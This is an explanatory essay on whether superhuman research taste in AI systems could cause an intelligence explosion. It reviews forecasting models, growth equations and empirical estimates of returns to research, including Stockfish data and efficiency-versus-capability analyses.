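AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, and companies have enough computing power for only a few large experiments at a time. Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten experiments. A star researcher learns something from three of them, while a very good researcher learns something from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights. The star is only 1.5 times as productive, but if the third insight adds 1% to annual revenue of $20 billion, it is worth $200 million a year.

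Star researchers may also be paid for managing teams, or for knowing the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, so their pay isn't good evidence of a large gap in researcher quality. Fame isn't either, because it also goes disproportionately to whoever is slightly ahead. The gap could still be large, since Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality.

The superstar effect supports one part of the Tastularity argument. If ten very good researchers can't replace one who is slightly better, a million copies of an ordinary AI researcher might not be able to either. Improving taste could then be worth much more than running extra copies.

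### How the AI Futures Model converts capability into taste

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI could automate and speed up AI research. The group expects better research taste to be the main driver of any intelligence explosion that happens without extra computing power. The results therefore depend heavily on how the model converts an AI system's capability into taste.

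The model measures capability by effective compute, and each doubling raises an AI system's taste by a fixed number of standard deviations on the scale of human researchers. The model converts these standard deviations into productivity per experiment. It sets the median researcher's productivity at 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, at 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies productivity by about 1.5. The table extends this rule beyond the human range and shows the effect of a higher estimate for the 99.9th-percentile researcher.

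| Standard deviations above the median | Productivity if the top researcher is at 3.7 | Productivity if the top researcher is at 4.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (90th percentile) | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 3.1 (99.9th percentile) | 3.7 | 4.35 |
| 6.2 | 14 | 19 |
| 9.3 | 51 | 82 |

The last row roughly corresponds to the model's "superintelligent AI researcher", whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. The model also caps taste, so growth far above the human range is slower than this rule implies.

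If the modellers had measured research ability in standard deviations, its returns would have been logarithmic, as in Felten's argument, because a fixed number of standard deviations per doubling is the same kind of return as a fixed number of Elo points per doubling. Converting standard deviations into productivity turns the logarithm into a power law, just as converting Elo into Bradley–Terry strength does. The choice of scale in chess is a convention, but productivity has real units, such as the number of experiments needed for a given advance, so it is a factual question whether each standard deviation multiplies productivity by the same amount.

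The direct evidence is a survey with 12 respondents. Their answers imply that the factor is about the same in the upper part of the human range as across the upper half. Nobody has data on researchers nine standard deviations above the median.

The model is also inconsistent with the Tastularity comment on how much human researchers differ. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile is only about 2.2 times as productive per experiment as one at the 90th. A researcher ten times as productive as one at the 90th percentile would be 6.7 standard deviations above the median, or about one person in 100 billion. Either the best researchers are less exceptional than the commenter thinks, or the distribution of researcher productivity has a much heavier tail than the model assumes.

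The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised several parameters, partly because of a forthcoming evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research.

| Forecaster | Productivity of the top researcher | Rate at which AI taste improves |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland, before the update | 3.7 | 2.1 |
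| Eli Lifland, after the update | 4 | 2.3 |
| Brendan Halstead | 4.35 | 2.69 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 4 | 3 |

Both parameters affect the exponent of the power law by which productivity grows with effective compute. Lifland's two small changes together raise that exponent by about 16%, and Kokotajlo's exponent is about 30% higher than Lifland's new one.

In the model, research effort on software is taste multiplied by the rate at which the company can run experiments. A shortage of computing power limits the experiments but not the taste. Better software raises effective compute, which raises taste again. Suppose each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste, and each doubling of software efficiency makes the next one 2^β times as hard. Taste alone can then make the loop accelerate if m is greater than β. This happened in 38% of simulations with Lifland's original parameters.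 Many of the other simulations also reached superintelligence quickly, and the median time from full automation of coding to superintelligence was about five years. The 2026 version adds the time needed to retrain models with improved software, which slows the loop somewhat.

The model leaves out the possibility that taste goes out of date. Researchers develop it by seeing which experiments work, so it may be less reliable when the field moves on to unfamiliar methods. An AI system would then need a steady supply of new experiments just to keep its taste from getting worse.

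### The shape of returns that an explosion needs

If we hold computing power fixed and count only gains from taste, software efficiency A in this model grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+m−β). This has the form dA/dt = kA^r, which economists often use, with r = 1+m−β. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, Ord explains, A reaches a vertical asymptote, meaning it passes every finite level before some fixed date.

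Felten's equation, with a rate of log A, is far below that threshold. Growth is faster than exponential only if the rate divided by A keeps rising without limit, and log A divided by A falls towards zero. Ord also points out that a rate of A log A, which the power-law equation doesn't cover, gives faster-than-exponential growth with no asymptote. The table starts each process at A = 10 and sets its speed so that the first tenfold increase takes one year.

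| Rate of growth | From 10 to 100 | From 100 to 1,000 | From 1,000 to 10,000 | Time to the asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log A | 1 year | 6.2 years | 45 years | None |
| A | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | None |
| A log A | 1 year | 0.58 years | 0.42 years | None |
| A^1.1 | 1 year | 0.79 years | 0.63 years | 4.9 years |
| A^1.5 | 1 year | 0.32 years | 0.10 years | 1.5 years |

Growth can be fast without an asymptote. After 4.8 years, the A log A process has reached about 10^28, while the A^1.1 process, which is about to become infinite, has reached about 10^20. If the real limit on AI software were below 10^28, A log A would reach it first.

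Ord thinks A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with log A, because they learn a little from each other. This differs from Felten's equation by a factor of A, because the number of researchers grows as well. Effects such as duplicated work could easily cancel the extra logarithm.

An asymptote is much harder to reach if improvement comes in steps. Training a new model takes time, and only the finished model can help design its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that A can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. With dA/dt = A² and a starting value of 2, continuous growth reaches infinity in half a year. If each generation takes a year and adds A² at the end, the sequence is 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, which grows extremely fast but always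 stays finite.

If each generation improves A by a fixed percentage, and generation times fall until they reach a minimum, growth accelerates for a while and then settles into a faster exponential. Ord finds it quite plausible that growth would follow this pattern and eventually level off at some ceiling.

A high ceiling allows a large increase in capability, but it needn't make the explosive phase last long. In the A^1.5 case, raising the ceiling from 10^6 to 10^12 would allow a million times more growth but add less than two days. Ord therefore considers such a model useful if it holds over many orders of magnitude, even if only briefly.

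### Returns to research on a chess engine

Forecasters can estimate the exponent from past research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the equation

(dA/dt)/A = θA^(−β)E^λ,

where A is the efficiency of the software, E is research effort and θ is a constant. A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly, and a λ below 1 means that doubling the effort at any one time less than doubles the speed of progress. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers, E is proportional to A, so A grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β). That exponent is above 1 exactly when the returns to research are above 1.

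The best data come from Stockfish, a chess engine. Its developers test proposed changes and estimate how many Elo points each new version gains. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests and converted the Elo gains into the increase in compute that would have improved play by the same amount. For example, if doubling compute adds 80 points, a change that adds 8 points is worth about 7% more compute.

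Felten's argument was about how well programs play chess, while this estimate is about how quickly people improve those programs. Elo is only an intermediate step in the calculation, so its logarithmic scale does not affect the result. Saturation should also have little effect, because near a ceiling a doubling of computing adds fewer points too.

The estimated returns are 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Doubling the total research effort makes the engine about 1.8 times as efficient. If the same held for AI systems improving themselves, each doubling of effort would less than double their efficiency, which is too little to double the effort again, so progress would slow down. But the uncertainty includes values above 1, and Epoch AI calls the result only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. The table compares this estimate with figures for other fields, mostly collected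 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Field | Returns to research | Range | Gain in efficiency from doubling research |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.32 | | 1.2 times |
| Chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.8 times |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.4 times |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.7 times |

The figures for AI are higher than the one for chess, but the data behind them are usually worse. In Epoch AI's estimates for four other kinds of software, including computer vision, the typical returns were above 1. Each estimate used a single average growth rate and measured effort by the number of published authors, and none was statistically distinguishable from 1. Hardware also improved throughout these periods, which let researchers try ideas they couldn't have tested before. With a fixed supply of computers, returns might be lower.

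All of these estimates concern the amount of research, not its quality. A Stockfish developer with better taste would propose better changes and need fewer tests for the same progress, but every test counts equally in the data. If Greenblatt's guess is right and better algorithms raise research labour to the power 1.3, the chess figure must be multiplied by 1.3. The result is 1.08, just enough for an explosion, so a guess about research taste can reverse the conclusion drawn from the best available data.

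### Efficiency and capability

Most models of the feedback loop define A as efficiency rather than intelligence, so a better system is one that does the same work with less computing. Ord objects that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not a real intelligence explosion. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that helped more than improving efficiency.

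*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes progress in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work they do on those tasks per unit of computing. The paper replaces an assumption that enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Under that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

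The speedup is limited unless AI can do a wide range of research tasks and there are enough computers to run it. If AI could do half of all research tasks instantly, people could concentrate on the other half, but research would be at most 5.9 times as fast under the paper's central assumption about how far one task can substitute for another. If AI could do every task, but the available computers supplied only as much labour as the existing staff, research could at most double in speed.

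An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency. The central estimates are 3.45 and 1.07, respectively. In simulations that varied the inputs across the published evidence, both were above 1 in 49% of cases. According to the paper, this figure should not be read as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development.

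Efficiency is the more doubtful condition. The paper combines four estimates of efficiency growth, which range from about 9% a year to more than a tripling each year. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the simulations produce an explosion. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

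The paper's definition of capability stops at the human level, though. If an AI system became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count that only as greater efficiency at that task. It would treat an excellent judge of experiments as equivalent to some number of mediocre ones, which contradicts Epoch AI's account of superstar pay. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

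### Measurements and judgements

The numbers that come from measurement mostly describe the quantity of research, while those that describe researcher quality are mostly judgements.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research on Stockfish | 0.83 | Measured, using records of tests and Elo gains |
| Returns to AI efficiency | 1.07 | Measured growth rates from different periods, pooled using judgement |
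| Returns to AI capability | 3.45 | Measured task lengths, plus assumptions about which tasks make up research |
| Best researchers compared with the 90th percentile | 10 times | One commenter's impression |
| Top researcher compared with the median | 3.7 to 4.35 times | Forecasters' judgement |
| Extra labour from better taste | Power of 1.3 instead of 1 | Greenblatt's guess |
| Simulations in which taste alone causes an explosion | 38% | Calculated mostly from judgements |

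Anthropic's TASTE benchmark measures the research taste of AI systems by comparing their judgments of AI safety research proposals with the preferences of experienced researchers. It includes only cases on which those researchers agree, which makes the reference answers more trustworthy. But a model that rightly disagreed with all of them would lose marks, so the benchmark can't detect better-than-human taste.

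*TastyBench* instead tests how well models predict how quickly papers will gather citations. A model could in principle do this better than any person, although citations depend on fame as well as quality. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary results from P-Zero Research's evaluation, which uses tasks with verifiable answers. Tests of this kind could also measure performance above the human level, which would show whether taste keeps improving with effective compute. A separate experiment would be needed to measure how much faster research goes when a better judge chooses which experiments to run.

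AI research output might grow greatly whether or not returns to superhuman researchers diminish. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model with eight. Most of its simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, and its author expects existing trends to lead to extremely powerful AI even without superhuman research taste. But the forecast assumes that computing power keeps growing, so it doesn't show how much superhuman researchers would achieve with existing computers.
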